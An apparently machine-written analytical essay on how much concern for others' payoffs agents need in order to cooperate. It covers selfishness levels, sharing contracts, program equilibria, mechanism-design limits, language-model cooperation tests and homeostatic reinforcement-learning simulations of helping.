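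Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turned this kind of calculation into a general measure. They add a fraction α of the total welfare of all players to each player's payoff:

what A pursues = A's payoff + α × (everyone's payoffs added together)

The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is also a Nash equilibrium. It equals what a player would gain by deviating from that outcome divided by what the group would lose. In the game above, a defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2/1 = 2.

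A level of 2 sounds much more demanding than a weight of 2/3, but they are the same requirement. Total welfare includes A's own payoff, so A's payoff counts 1 + α times and B's counts α times. The weight on B relative to A is therefore w = α/(1 + α), which is 2/3 when α is 2. Anyone comparing thresholds between papers has to check whose welfare the weight falls on. The same conversion works for their other games:

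| Game | Selfishness level α | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| n-player prisoner's dilemma: cooperating costs c and gives b to each other player | c / (b(n − 1) − c) | c / (b(n − 1)) |
| Public goods game: contributions are multiplied by m, then split equally among n players | (1 − m/n) / (m − 1) | (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) |
| Tragedy of the commons | infinite | 1 |

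Group size has opposite effects in the two n-player games. With c = 1 and b = 2, the weight needed in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 0.5 with two players to 0.125 with five, because the same act benefits more players. In the public goods game with contributions doubled, the weight rises from 1/3 with four players to almost 1/2 with a hundred, because a contributor gets back a smaller share of what it puts in.

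The infinite level for the commons comes from a technicality, so it weakens the case for concern less than it seems to, even though shared resources are the standard example of a social dilemma. Suppose two agents choose how much to take, and each earns its own take multiplied by (1 − the total take). The best total comes when each takes 0.25 and earns 0.125. If A takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024 and B loses 0.0025, so a weight of 0.96 on B's loss would stop A. If A takes 0.251, the weight has to be 0.996. For any weight below 1, some small enough excess is still worth taking.

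But very small excesses do little harm. In this example, selfish agents reach 89 per cent of the best possible total, and agents with w = 0.5 reach 98 per cent. The selfishness level reflects only whether the players reach the exact optimum, so it can make a game look hopeless even when moderate concern would bring them close to it.

The selfishness level can also make a game look too easy. In a stag hunt, each agent does best by matching its partner's choice. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0, but wary agents may still both defect. Willis and colleagues apply a stricter test by requiring cooperation to be dominant. Their stag hunt, with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, passes only when w is at least 1/2.

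### When fairness counts as well as the total

These thresholds all assume that an agent's concern is for the sum of payoffs, however unequally the players share it. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced payoffs with their logarithms, so that doubling a small payoff counts as much as doubling a large one. An agent then pursues log(own payoff) + α log(partner's payoff). Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches

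log(T/R) / log(R/S),

where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and S is what the exploited cooperator gets. They call this threshold the altruism level.

The formula fails for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every payoff gives 6, 4, 2, 1 and an altruism level of log 1.5 / log 4, or about 0.29. Exploitation now cuts the partner's payoff from 4 to 1, so the agent needs less concern to refrain. Adding 10 instead raises the level to about 0.55. The selfishness level is 2 in all three versions because adding a constant doesn't affect it. Under a fairness objective, how much concern is enough depends on where the scale of welfare starts, which game theory can't determine.

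Mutual defection also remains stable when the altruism level α is low. With payoffs 6, 4, 2, 1, an agent facing a defector still prefers to defect until α reaches about 0.63, because cooperating would halve its own payoff to raise that of a partner that is already doing well. Between 0.29 and 0.63, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one the agents reach depends on where they start.

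### Contracts that do the work of concern

Willis and colleagues use a contract to give selfish agents the incentives of caring ones. Before playing, each agent agrees to give its partner a fixed share of whatever it earns. Suppose each keeps 60 per cent and gives away 40 per cent. If both cooperate, each still ends up with 3. A lone defector earns 5 but keeps only 3, so it gains nothing by defecting. If the agents keep slightly less than 60 per cent, a lone defector ends up worse off than if it had cooperated.

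Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of their own earnings that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant. At a level of 0.6, an agent receives 0.6 of each unit it earns and 0.4 of each unit its partner earns. The ratio of 0.4 to 0.6 is 2/3, the same as the concern weight calculated above. Under the contract, the agent acts as if it had w = 2/3, but it values only its own income and would defect again if the contract lapsed.

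Selfish agents have a reason to sign, since the contract gives each of them 3 instead of 1. But they may refuse in other dilemmas, such as the game of chicken, where defecting is the better choice only against a partner that cooperates. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate would get 4 by defecting and only 3 under the contract.

With more than two agents, equal sharing can make each agent give away more than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, each of whom can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next player. If each player gives equal shares of its earnings to the other two, it can keep at most 3/5 before taking becomes the better choice, so each of the others must get 1/5. If each gives a share only to the player whose choice benefits it, it can keep 3/4. The difference grows with the size of the ring. With 20 players, each can keep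 about 14 per cent of its earnings under equal sharing, but still 75 per cent under targeted sharing.

In the three-player ring, both contracts give a player the same stake in the one player it affects, equal to one third of its stake in itself. The extra transfers under equal sharing go to players whose behaviour doesn't affect the player making the transfer. In terms of concern, an agent in the ring needs to care about the player its actions affect, and caring about anyone else adds nothing to cooperation.

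Willis and colleagues assume a currency that all agents value equally and some way to make agreements binding. The best contract also quickly gets harder to calculate, because each added player doubles the number of possible outcomes. Their program took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17, and writing down a 30-player game would take about 30 billion numbers. Later work estimates self-interest levels in simulated worlds, where there is no payoff table to start from. No such contract would help a partner that can neither pay nor do anything in return.

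### Programs that read each other

Software agents can let a partner inspect their decision procedure before it acts, which people mostly cannot do. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) traces this definition to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work. The concept is of interest because inspecting code lets players make credible commitments that are impossible in an ordinary one-shot game (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025).

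The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects. This approach is very fragile, since two copies that differ only in a variable name will defect on each other.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes two sturdier designs. One, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two of them meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on. If ε is 0.05, each level has a 5 per cent chance of stopping, so the chain ends after about 20 levels on average. The last level always cooperates and each level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate.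 A program that always defects against the Fair Bot gets 5 in 5 per cent of cases and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, when it could have had 3 by cooperating.

The other design cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose two such programs play each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so it would be true that both cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that when a system can prove this kind of conditional about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists and both programs cooperate. Oesterheld showed that the two designs also cooperate with each other, which matters because agents built by different people are unlikely to share a design.

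Players with w = 0 could use any of these programs in a game they play only once, so the programs are a counterexample to the claim that cooperation requires concern, and one that doesn't rely on repetition. Still, a program that always defects is in equilibrium with itself here too, so readable code creates the same problem of choosing between equilibria as repetition does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found pairs of programs that one would expect to defect against each other but that cooperate, and pairs that do the reverse. They argue that even the outcomes of single games between readable programs remain poorly understood. Trained neural networks present a more basic difficulty, because reading a network's weights is much easier than proving what the network will do.

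### Where contracts leave a gap

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested agents produce good outcomes. But a contract can only reward or punish what somebody can verify. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to argue that prosocial agents can reach better outcomes than incentives alone can produce. If the argument holds in general, it restores a version of the claim that cooperation needs concern, at least where the goal is the best possible outcome.

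In their model, the world can be in many states, and a contract can only set rules for groups of states, so two states in the same group get the same rule even if the best actions in them differ. The central assumption, strict incontractibility, is that under any mechanism there is a positive probability of reaching a state where no outcome with the highest total welfare is an equilibrium for self-interested agents. The theorem is that expected welfare under any such mechanism then falls short of the maximum by at least the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest loss from missing the best outcome.

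Prosocial agents can close the gap. Huang and colleagues weight total welfare as Apt and Schäfer do, and prove that above some finite weight the best outcome is an equilibrium in every state. The agents must be able to observe which state they are in, even though the contract can't distinguish between states. The theorem also applies only when all agents give total welfare the same weight.

The problem is that the assumption is very close to the conclusion. If no best outcome is an equilibrium in some states, then any equilibrium the agents reach in those states is worse than the best, so the average must fall short. That is essentially the whole proof. The result therefore depends on when the assumption is true, and a contract's inability to distinguish states isn't enough to make it true. Suppose two agents should both turn left in some states and both turn right in others. A contract with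 the same terms in both cases can still reward them for matching, and agents that see the state will match on the correct side.

Huang and colleagues give conditions under which the assumption follows. In one, some profitable defection leaves exactly the same evidence as cooperation, so the contract must pay the same in both cases and can't offset the gain from defecting. In another, the gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty the contract can impose. Both are realistic, because employers can't observe effort perfectly and a small firm can't pay an unlimited fine. The paper's argument depends on these conditions, and they support a narrower conclusion than its title. Huang and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that "no realistic mechanism" removes the loss, while the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, has "no common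 mechanism". They also accept that the assumption fails when contracts can cover everything, or when payments for the right outcome have no limit.

Economists have had this argument before. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that parties who can't describe future events in advance may still be able to write an optimal contract in terms of payoffs. Among other conditions, the parties must be able to forecast those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Oliver Hart and John Moore, and separately Ilya Segal, disputed whether real parties can make such a commitment, and Huang and colleagues agree with these critics.

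Repeated interaction can also sustain cooperation without concern, despite the theorem. Two partners can often both see that one of them is slacking, even though neither could prove it in court. A court couldn't enforce a contract against the slacker, but the other partner can refuse to work with them again. Huang and colleagues' result compares concern with contracts, and self-interested agents that expect to meet again don't rely on contracts alone.

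The size of the loss also matters, because a strictly positive loss may be tiny. For their experiments, Huang and colleagues added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the prisoner's dilemma. Applying their construction to the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, and supposing that a contract rules out defection completely, leaves this game:

| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| A works hard | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3.00 |
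| A slacks | 3.00, 2.17 | 2.00, 2.00 |

Each agent wants to slack if the other works and to work if the other slacks. The stable outcomes have one slacker and a total of 5.17, against a maximum of 5.33. So the contract recovers all but 3 per cent of the possible welfare if the agents can settle who slacks. If they can't, both may slack, and the total drops to 4. Concern would fix this, but its weight has to be substantial. Slacking raises A's payoff by 0.33 and lowers B's by 0.50, so w must again be at least 2/3.

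### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues ran this hidden-effort game on five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave a third set neither instruction. Pairs played with no agreement, with a written agreement that nobody enforced, or with an agreement that a program enforced. These are the average percentages of prisoner's dilemma games in which the pair reached the best possible total:

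| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced agreement | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Prosocial agents beat selfish ones by about 60 percentage points under enforced agreements. When effort was not part of the game, so that the agreement could cover everything relevant, the gap was 16 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.36). This fits the theory. A stag hunt with hidden effort gave similar results.

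The measure exaggerates the harm, however, because a pair that just misses the best total scores the same as one that fails completely. Selfish agents under enforced agreements earned 63 per cent of what prosocial agents earned without any agreement in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 per cent in the stag hunt. The prosocial result is also less impressive than it looks, because telling an agent to maximise the total in a game with one best total more or less gives it the answer.

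The middle column is the most informative, and it casts doubt on the conclusion that agents must be built to be prosocial. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's weight on total welfare from how it played the simple games with no agreement and no instruction. GPT-4o's weight was at least 4.1, equivalent to a w of about 0.8, while the other four models' weights were at or near zero. With an agreement that nobody enforced, uninstructed agents still reached the best total in almost nine games out of ten. For Gemma 4 31B, adding the agreement raised the share of games that reached the best total from none to all.

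An unenforced agreement doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that puts a fixed weight of zero on its partner's payoff should ignore it. The models may have learned to keep promises from human writing, or they may have treated the agreement as another instruction. Either way, a stable concern for the partner's payoff doesn't seem to explain their response.

The other test was a fishing game in which agents repeatedly harvest a shared pond. Averaged over all the contract types, moving the agents from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the total catch by about 120 units and made the fishery last about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by only about 30 units. Enforced contracts did not raise it, and they lowered it by about 28 units when the fish regrew at a known rate.

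The limits of contracts can't explain that last failure, because a perfect contract is possible when the regrowth rate is known. The models wrote bad contracts, with catch limits far below what the pond could sustain, and when a contract was provably inefficient they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. Better drafting might close much of this gap without any change in what the agents value. CoopEval, another 2026 project, benchmarks language models on mechanisms for sustaining cooperation.

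Huang and colleagues also concede that their prosocial agents are easy to exploit and that a single defector can cause a collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code for prosociality before agreeing to work together. Cooperation based on concern would then depend on the same kind of verification that allows selfish programs to cooperate.

### When concern makes things worse

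Concern can also do harm when every agent has it. Huang and colleagues mention a 2010 result by Ioannis Caragiannis and others, who found altruism harmful in atomic congestion games, where a limited number of players choose routes or resources that get slower as more players use them.

For example, suppose two drivers, A and B, live at opposite ends of a town, each beside a road out. Each road takes 10 minutes if one car uses it and 20 minutes if both do, and crossing the town takes 15. Each driver habitually crosses town to use the road beside the other's house, so both trips take 25 minutes. If A switches to the nearer road, which B is also using, A's trip falls to 20 minutes and B's rises to 35.

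A selfish driver switches to save the 5 minutes. B's trip would then take 35 minutes, so B switches too, and both trips take 10. But a driver with w above 0.5 doesn't switch, because B's loss of 10 minutes outweighs its own gain of 5. Two considerate drivers can therefore keep taking 25 minutes each, even though both trips would take 10 if they both switched.

If the drivers started with the nearby roads, they would keep to them at any weight. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that when every agent gives total welfare the same weight, a best outcome that is already an equilibrium remains one. Concern does harm here by keeping drivers in a bad arrangement that selfish drivers would have abandoned. Altruism therefore looks much better in results about the best equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer cite a bound by Po-An Chen and colleagues for congestion games whose delays grow in proportion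 to traffic. In the best equilibrium, total delay is at most 2/(1 + w) times the minimum, so the limit falls from twice the minimum for selfish players to exactly the minimum at w = 1.

Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games are not social dilemmas, because no route is always the cooperative one and the best choice depends on what the others do. They are correct, so congestion games don't contradict their theorem. But their reply doesn't help a designer who has to choose a concern weight before knowing which kind of game the agents will face. The two drivers needed a way to agree to switch at the same time, and a higher w would only have made each more reluctant to switch first.

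## The simulation that couples one agent's needs to another's

Game theory takes payoffs as given. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent's reward comes from the state of its simulated body, and the experiment varies whose body counts toward that reward. How much we can learn about concern from their results depends on how the reward works.

### Reward as a fall in need

In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives the reward from the needs of a body. Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on it, which dominated his field in the 1940s and 1950s: animals learn to do whatever reduces their unmet needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating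 reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the idea a modern mathematical form. Each bodily quantity has a set point, the drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

reward = drive before − drive after

In two of Yoshida and Man's worlds, an agent's energy has a set point of 0 and its drive is its energy squared. At an energy of −0.5, the drive is 0.25. A piece of food worth 0.1 would raise energy to −0.4 and lower the drive to 0.16, for a reward of 0.09. The same food would give a reward of 0.01 at an energy of −0.1. At the set point it would give a reward of −0.01, because the agent would have eaten too much.

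Rewards of this kind add up in an unusual way. Without discounting, the successive terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) + … = starting drive − final drive

An agent that starved for most of its life and ate at the end would score as well as one that ate regularly. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting solves this. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

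so the agent does best by keeping its drive low throughout, and sooner rather than later.

Because drive is a distance, it can't be negative, so the return can never exceed the starting drive. An agent that starts at its set point can therefore get a return of at most zero, however long it lives. Rewards also stop when an episode (one run of the simulation, from start to reset) ends, which gives the same return as keeping the last drive for ever. An agent that is well fed at that point loses nothing. This matters because the death of either agent ends the episode in all of Yoshida and Man's worlds.

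The method works in much more complicated bodies. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues used the squared distance to train a simulated four-legged animal to find food and balance two nutrients (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, 2024). Changing the weight on each nutrient changed the animal's long-term diet.

### Four conditions and one shared reward

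Keramati and Gutkin left open how to extend their theory to social rewards, which have no obvious set point of their own. Yoshida and Man's answer is to borrow the partner's. They compared four versions of the agent:

| Condition | Agent observes partner's energy | Agent's drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | own |
| Cognitive | yes | own |
| Affective | no | own + 0.5 × partner's |
| Full | yes | own + 0.5 × partner's |

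Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula, with D for drive, gives

reward to A = (fall in D of A) + 0.5 × (fall in D of B)

The first term is the reward A would get with no coupling. The second is half the value of B's own fall in drive. Affective coupling is therefore algebraically the same as a shared reward with w = 0.5, in which half of B's homeostatic reward is added to A's. The experiment compares agents that have a shared reward with agents that don't, so it can't show that concern does anything a shared reward would not.

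The formula also has the same shape as the one for the four-legged animal. A coupled agent treats its partner's energy as a second nutrient that counts half as much as its own. Suppose it has one piece of food worth 0.1, its own energy is −0.2 and its partner's is −0.5. Eating the food earns 0.03, while passing it earns half of 0.09, or 0.045, so passing is better on this step. If the agent's own energy were −0.4, eating would earn 0.07 and would be better. So even with a fixed weight, a hungrier agent helps less. Something similar may hold for animals. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which an energy deficit hindered helping.

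Sanyal argues that coupling in the follow-up model is more than a relabelled social reward. The agent in this model doesn't learn. It plans by simulating its own future and scoring four internal quantities, including stand-ins for mood and arousal. The partner's distress enters before the agent computes these quantities, and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. To test the mechanism, Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it a wrong value for the partner's energy, and helping stopped in both cases.

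The test does show that helping depended on the coupling. But it can't distinguish the coupling from a shared reward, because deleting a shared reward would also stop an agent from helping. One of the four quantities is the agent's distress plus the weighted distress of its partner, so the partner's distress lowers the score directly. The agent pursues much the same thing in both cases, and the difference seems to lie in where the designer adds the term for the partner.

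### A helper with endless food

In the food-sharing world, each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step and stays there until it gets food. At each step the helper either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes, which makes its partner's energy High. The episode ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

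Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times. Helpers in the none condition rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Observing the partner's energy alone made little difference. Coupled helpers kept both agents going for long episodes. In the affective condition, helpers could not see when the partner was Low, so they passed food very often and oversupplied it. Helpers in the full condition passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

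The rules are simple enough that we can work out by hand the smallest weight at which a helper should share. The calculation below is arithmetic on those rules, not an experimental result.

Suppose the helper passes whenever its partner is Low and eats otherwise. While the partner is High, the helper eats and stays High too. After ten steps on average, the partner drops to Low. The helper then passes once, which restores the partner but leaves the helper without food for a step, with a 1 in 10 chance of dropping to Low itself. If it does, it recovers by eating on the next step. The partner is therefore Low in 1 step out of 11, and the helper in 1 out of 110.

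If the helper always eats, it is never Low, and its partner is permanently Low once it has dropped. A Low state adds the same amount to the drive of either agent, so the two policies can be compared by counting Low steps and giving the partner's a weight of w:

- always eating: 0 + w × 1
- sharing: 1/110 + w × 1/11

Sharing has the lower total once the weight w exceeds p², or 0.01, where p is the probability of dropping to Low. With discounting, the exact threshold is slightly higher at p(1 − γ) + γp², or about 0.011 for Yoshida and Man's γ of 0.99. Even an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next step, would share at any weight above 0.1. Whether the episode ends doesn't affect these thresholds, because a helper that only eats earns nothing more once the partner is Low.

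So the weight of 0.5 was more than 40 times what the task required. A helper that counted its partner's hunger at a fiftieth of its own should still share, if it learned well. In practice, a very small weight might fail because it gives the learning algorithm only a faint signal. But the experiment gives no reason to think that prosocial behaviour requires substantial concern, although a reader who sees only "none" and "affective" on a graph could easily conclude that it does.

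The threshold is low in the food-sharing world because the food never runs out, so a helper that passes food gives up only one step of protection against a small risk. Sanyal's one-step task had a single piece of food, worth 0.25 units of energy to whichever agent got it. Giving it away was close to a one-for-one trade, so the helper had to weight its partner's energy nearly as much as its own, at about 0.91.

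The same counting explains the surplus feeding. If a helper with w = 0.5 can't see its partner, its best schedule for passing food at fixed intervals is to alternate between passing and eating. Each agent is then Low in 1 step out of 20. If the helper can see its partner, it needs to pass food in only 1 step out of 11, and the weighted total of Low steps falls by about a quarter. Observing the partner is therefore useful, but only when the partner's energy affects the helper's reward.

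### Help that costs almost nothing

The grid world adds distance between the food and the partner. It has five positions in a row, with food at the right end and the partner confined to the left, so the helper has to pick up food, carry it across and pass it. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each piece of food. The episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1, so a helper can kill its partner by overfeeding it.

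Again, only the coupled helpers learned to share. In the affective condition, the partner's drive varied widely, probably because the helper could not see the partner's energy and fed the partner at all levels of hunger.

The helper has to travel here, unlike in the food-sharing world, but travelling uses no extra energy, so this may not be a more demanding test of concern. One piece of food covers about 33 steps of ordinary consumption. A delivery takes 10 steps: one to pick up the food, four to cross, one to pass it and four to come back. The helper's own meal takes two more. The helper can therefore feed both agents in 12 of every 33 or so steps without missing a meal.

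A selfish helper in the grid is in much the same position as Silk's chimpanzees, which could feed a neighbour without losing anything themselves. It gains nothing from a delivery and, if it times its trips well, loses nothing either. With w = 0, feeding the partner and letting it starve can earn the same return, so training gives the agent no reason to learn to feed it. With almost any positive weight, feeding earns a higher return. The grid result shows that indifferent learners don't help, but it doesn't show how learners behave when helping requires a real sacrifice.

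### When the partner can act

In both of these worlds the partner can do nothing for the helper, which rules out reciprocity. But in the two-dimensional field, both agents can move around, pick up food, eat it and pass it to each other when they are close. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and will starve unless the other brings it food. While both agents can move, each also has a 0.0005 probability per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7. The episode ends when either agent's energy falls below −1.

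Coupled agents learned to rescue each other. Yoshida and Man show one collecting a pellet, returning to a partner that can't move and getting it going again. The reward for this is easy to calculate. Feeding a partner at −0.7 lifts it to −0.6 and lowers its drive from 0.49 to 0.36. With the weight of 0.5 and the scaling factor of 100 that Yoshida and Man used in the grid, the rescuer earns 6.5. (Yoshida and Man's workshop version puts the value of food in this world at 0.3 instead of 0.1, which would make the reward 16.5.)

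Agents in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions did not learn to help, and their episodes stayed short. This seems at first to be the best evidence that prosocial behaviour needs concern, because even an agent without concern could benefit from helping if the agent it rescued later returned the favour. The result does not explain why reciprocity failed to develop.

Impatience partly explains the failure. An agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps on average, and at γ = 0.99 a benefit that far away is worth almost nothing. Some accidents come sooner, so averaging the discount over all possible dates makes a future rescue worth about 5 per cent of a rescue now. That is small, but carrying a pellet across the field takes very little effort, so impatience alone may not explain the failure.

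The rules of the world explain it better. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent whose partner is stranded is safe from accidents, and rescuing the partner would put it at risk again. If it does nothing, the partner takes about 300 steps to fall from −0.7 to −1. In that time the selfish agent can eat until it reaches its set point, and then the episode ends with no loss to it. Later help from the partner could only make up for part of the harm from a later accident. A selfish agent that is already well fed therefore gains nothing by continuing the episode, even in the best case where the partner returns the help.

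This follows from the published rules, not from any record of how the agents behaved while a partner was stranded. If it is right, the two-dimensional field was not a fair test of reciprocity, because each agent's reward depended only on its own drive, which was lower without the rescue. Both agents used the same neural network and learned from each other's experience, which ought to have favoured reciprocity because any tendency to rescue would have appeared in both, but this did not change how each agent was rewarded.

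A fairer test would give the partner something to trade. The two-nutrient body would suit this test if each agent could gather only the nutrient the other needs. Feeding the partner could then lower an agent's own drive a few steps later, so selfish learners could discover a benefit from feeding each other.

### Reading hunger from an expression

All of this assumes that the helper receives its partner's exact energy level. Animals have to judge each other's state from outward signs, so Yoshida and Man added such signs to the simulation. A fixed neural network with random weights turns each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers that the other agent can see. Both agents have the same network, as members of a species might share the same facial reactions.

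The helper can observe both its own energy and its own expression, so it can learn to estimate energy from expression. Yoshida and Man call the network that does this a self-decoder. The helper then applies the self-decoder to its partner's expression and uses the resulting estimate of the partner's energy to compute the coupled drive. This assumes that the partner is built like the helper. A method used in larger games, in which an agent estimates others' rewards from its own experience, makes the same assumption.

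The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the grid, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over 20 training runs. In the cognitive and full conditions, the helper observed either the partner's raw expression or the decoder's reading of it.

| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
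| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never eats reaches −1 after 333 steps. The figures for the cognitive condition are all close to this, so those partners probably got almost no food. With a trained decoder, coupled helpers kept their partners alive six to eight times as long. The full condition has higher averages than the affective one, but the intervals overlap, so these runs don't show how much the helper gains in the grid by also observing its partner.

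The results in the right-hand column surprised Yoshida and Man. An untrained decoder has random weights, so its output does not estimate anything. Yet partners of coupled helpers still lived several times longer on average than partners of helpers that only observed. The intervals are very wide, as they would be if some runs succeeded and others failed. The effect did not appear in the food-sharing world, and Yoshida and Man suggest that it may have to do with energy being continuous in the grid.

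A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a random decoder's output still varies with the partner's energy, because the expression does. The coupled helper earns reward by bringing that output close to zero. If the output happens to be near zero at some energy between −1 and 1, the helper will feed its partner just often enough to hold its energy there, and the partner survives. That energy may be far from the set point, but the helper's reward doesn't penalize the distance.

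If this is what happened, the helper was stabilising a meaningless number that depended on its partner's energy, and the partner survived as a side effect. The helper was not pursuing its partner's welfare in any useful sense. This would count against the claim that an internalised motivation for the well-being of others is a minimal requirement, because a motivation concerning the partner kept the partner alive without being about its well-being. Plotting the energy level at which each untrained helper kept its partner would be an easy way to test this explanation.

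Even a trained decoder is limited, because it learns only from energy levels that the helper has been through itself. A helper that has always eaten well has few examples of severe hunger to learn from. The partner in the simulation also can't control its expression, so it can't fake need. Outside the simulation, an agent that responds to signs of need gives others a reason to fake them.

### Common fate without concern

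Yoshida and Man measure success by how long both agents survive, but they didn't train any of the agents to survive. The selfish helper in the food-sharing world does perfectly by its own reward, even though it looks like a failure on the graphs. It eats at every step, its drive stays at the minimum, and it loses no reward when its partner starves and the episode ends.

In Yoshida and Man's version, the rule that both agents die together gives the helper no selfish reason to share, because a reward for falls in drive puts no value on staying alive. Sanyal worried that the partner's death would act as a hidden incentive, and removed the rule in the follow-up.

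Suppose instead that the helper earned 1 point for every step it survived, still with w = 0. This is also a calculation, not an experiment. If the helper never passes food, a partner that starts High drops to Low after about ten steps, and the episode ends ten steps later. Those 20 or so steps are worth about 18 points at γ = 0.99. If the helper passes food whenever the partner is Low, neither agent stays Low for long, and the episode runs to the cap of 2,000 steps, worth almost exactly 100 points. Sharing is now the better policy, even though the helper gives its partner's welfare no weight.

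A small bonus is enough. If the helper keeps its usual reward for falls in drive (with a scaling factor of 1) and also earns 0.001 for each step survived, a longer life adds about 0.1 to its return. The risk it occasionally takes by passing lowers its return by less than 0.03.

Under common fate, however, an agent rewarded for its own low drive and survival has no reason to feed its partner before the last moment. If it waits until the partner has been Low for nine steps, the partner is hungry for nearly half its life, compared with 1 step in 11 if the helper passes food at once. To time this well, the helper has to know how long the partner has been Low. Selfish agents would therefore benefit from observing their partners, which was useless to them in the actual experiment.

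The incentive also weakens when the danger is distant. In the grid, an unfed partner lasts about 333 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the steps after that make up less than 4 per cent of the total value of surviving. A helper that can see its partner's energy could respond when it runs low, but one that can't would have to learn from a very weak signal that its episodes last longer when it makes deliveries.

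None of this would count as concern on the functional reading, because the helper feeds its partner as a means to its own survival. If the rules changed so that only the helper's own death ended the episode, it would stop as soon as it had learned of the change. The partner's survival also fully compensates the helper for its help. Changing one line of the reward would let self-interest produce sharing in the food-sharing world, where otherwise only concern does, even though the bodies, the food and the partner's inability to reciprocate would stay the same.

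Yoshida and Man's positive result is therefore more informative than their negative one. Agents trained with an ordinary learning algorithm and a shared reward learned to share in three different worlds. In two of those worlds, Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to estimate their partner's need using what they had learned from their own bodies, and these agents learned to share too. Those outcomes were not guaranteed, whereas the negative result nearly follows from the reward formula, because nothing the partner did or suffered in these worlds could improve a selfish agent's own drive.

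Yoshida and Man also make a narrower claim, that "homeostats motivated by self-regulation" need coupling for prosocial behaviour to arise. This is closer to what they showed than the sentence about a minimal requirement, but it still needs a condition. Even without coupling, a homeostat can lower its own drive by keeping its partner alive if that partner gathers food for both of them or warns it of danger. The result holds for agents that are rewarded only for reducing their own needs and whose partners have no effect on those needs.

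## Simulations with shared rewards and social preferences

Yoshida and Man's coupled drive is one of several ways to build concern into a learning agent. Since about 2018, other researchers have trained groups of agents in larger social dilemmas, adding a term for the other agents' outcomes to each agent's reward. In most of these games a cooperator also shares in the gains, so these studies test the effect of concern in settings where self-interested learners might cooperate without it.

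### One formula and its variants

Most of these agents pursue the same kind of sum:

what the agent pursues = its own reward + a function of how everyone has done recently

The main versions differ only in the function:

| Preference | What it adds to the agent's own reward |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | α × (average outcome of the others) |
| Social value orientation | α × (cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × average outcome of the others) |
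| Inequity aversion | −α × (how far the others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far they are behind, on average) |
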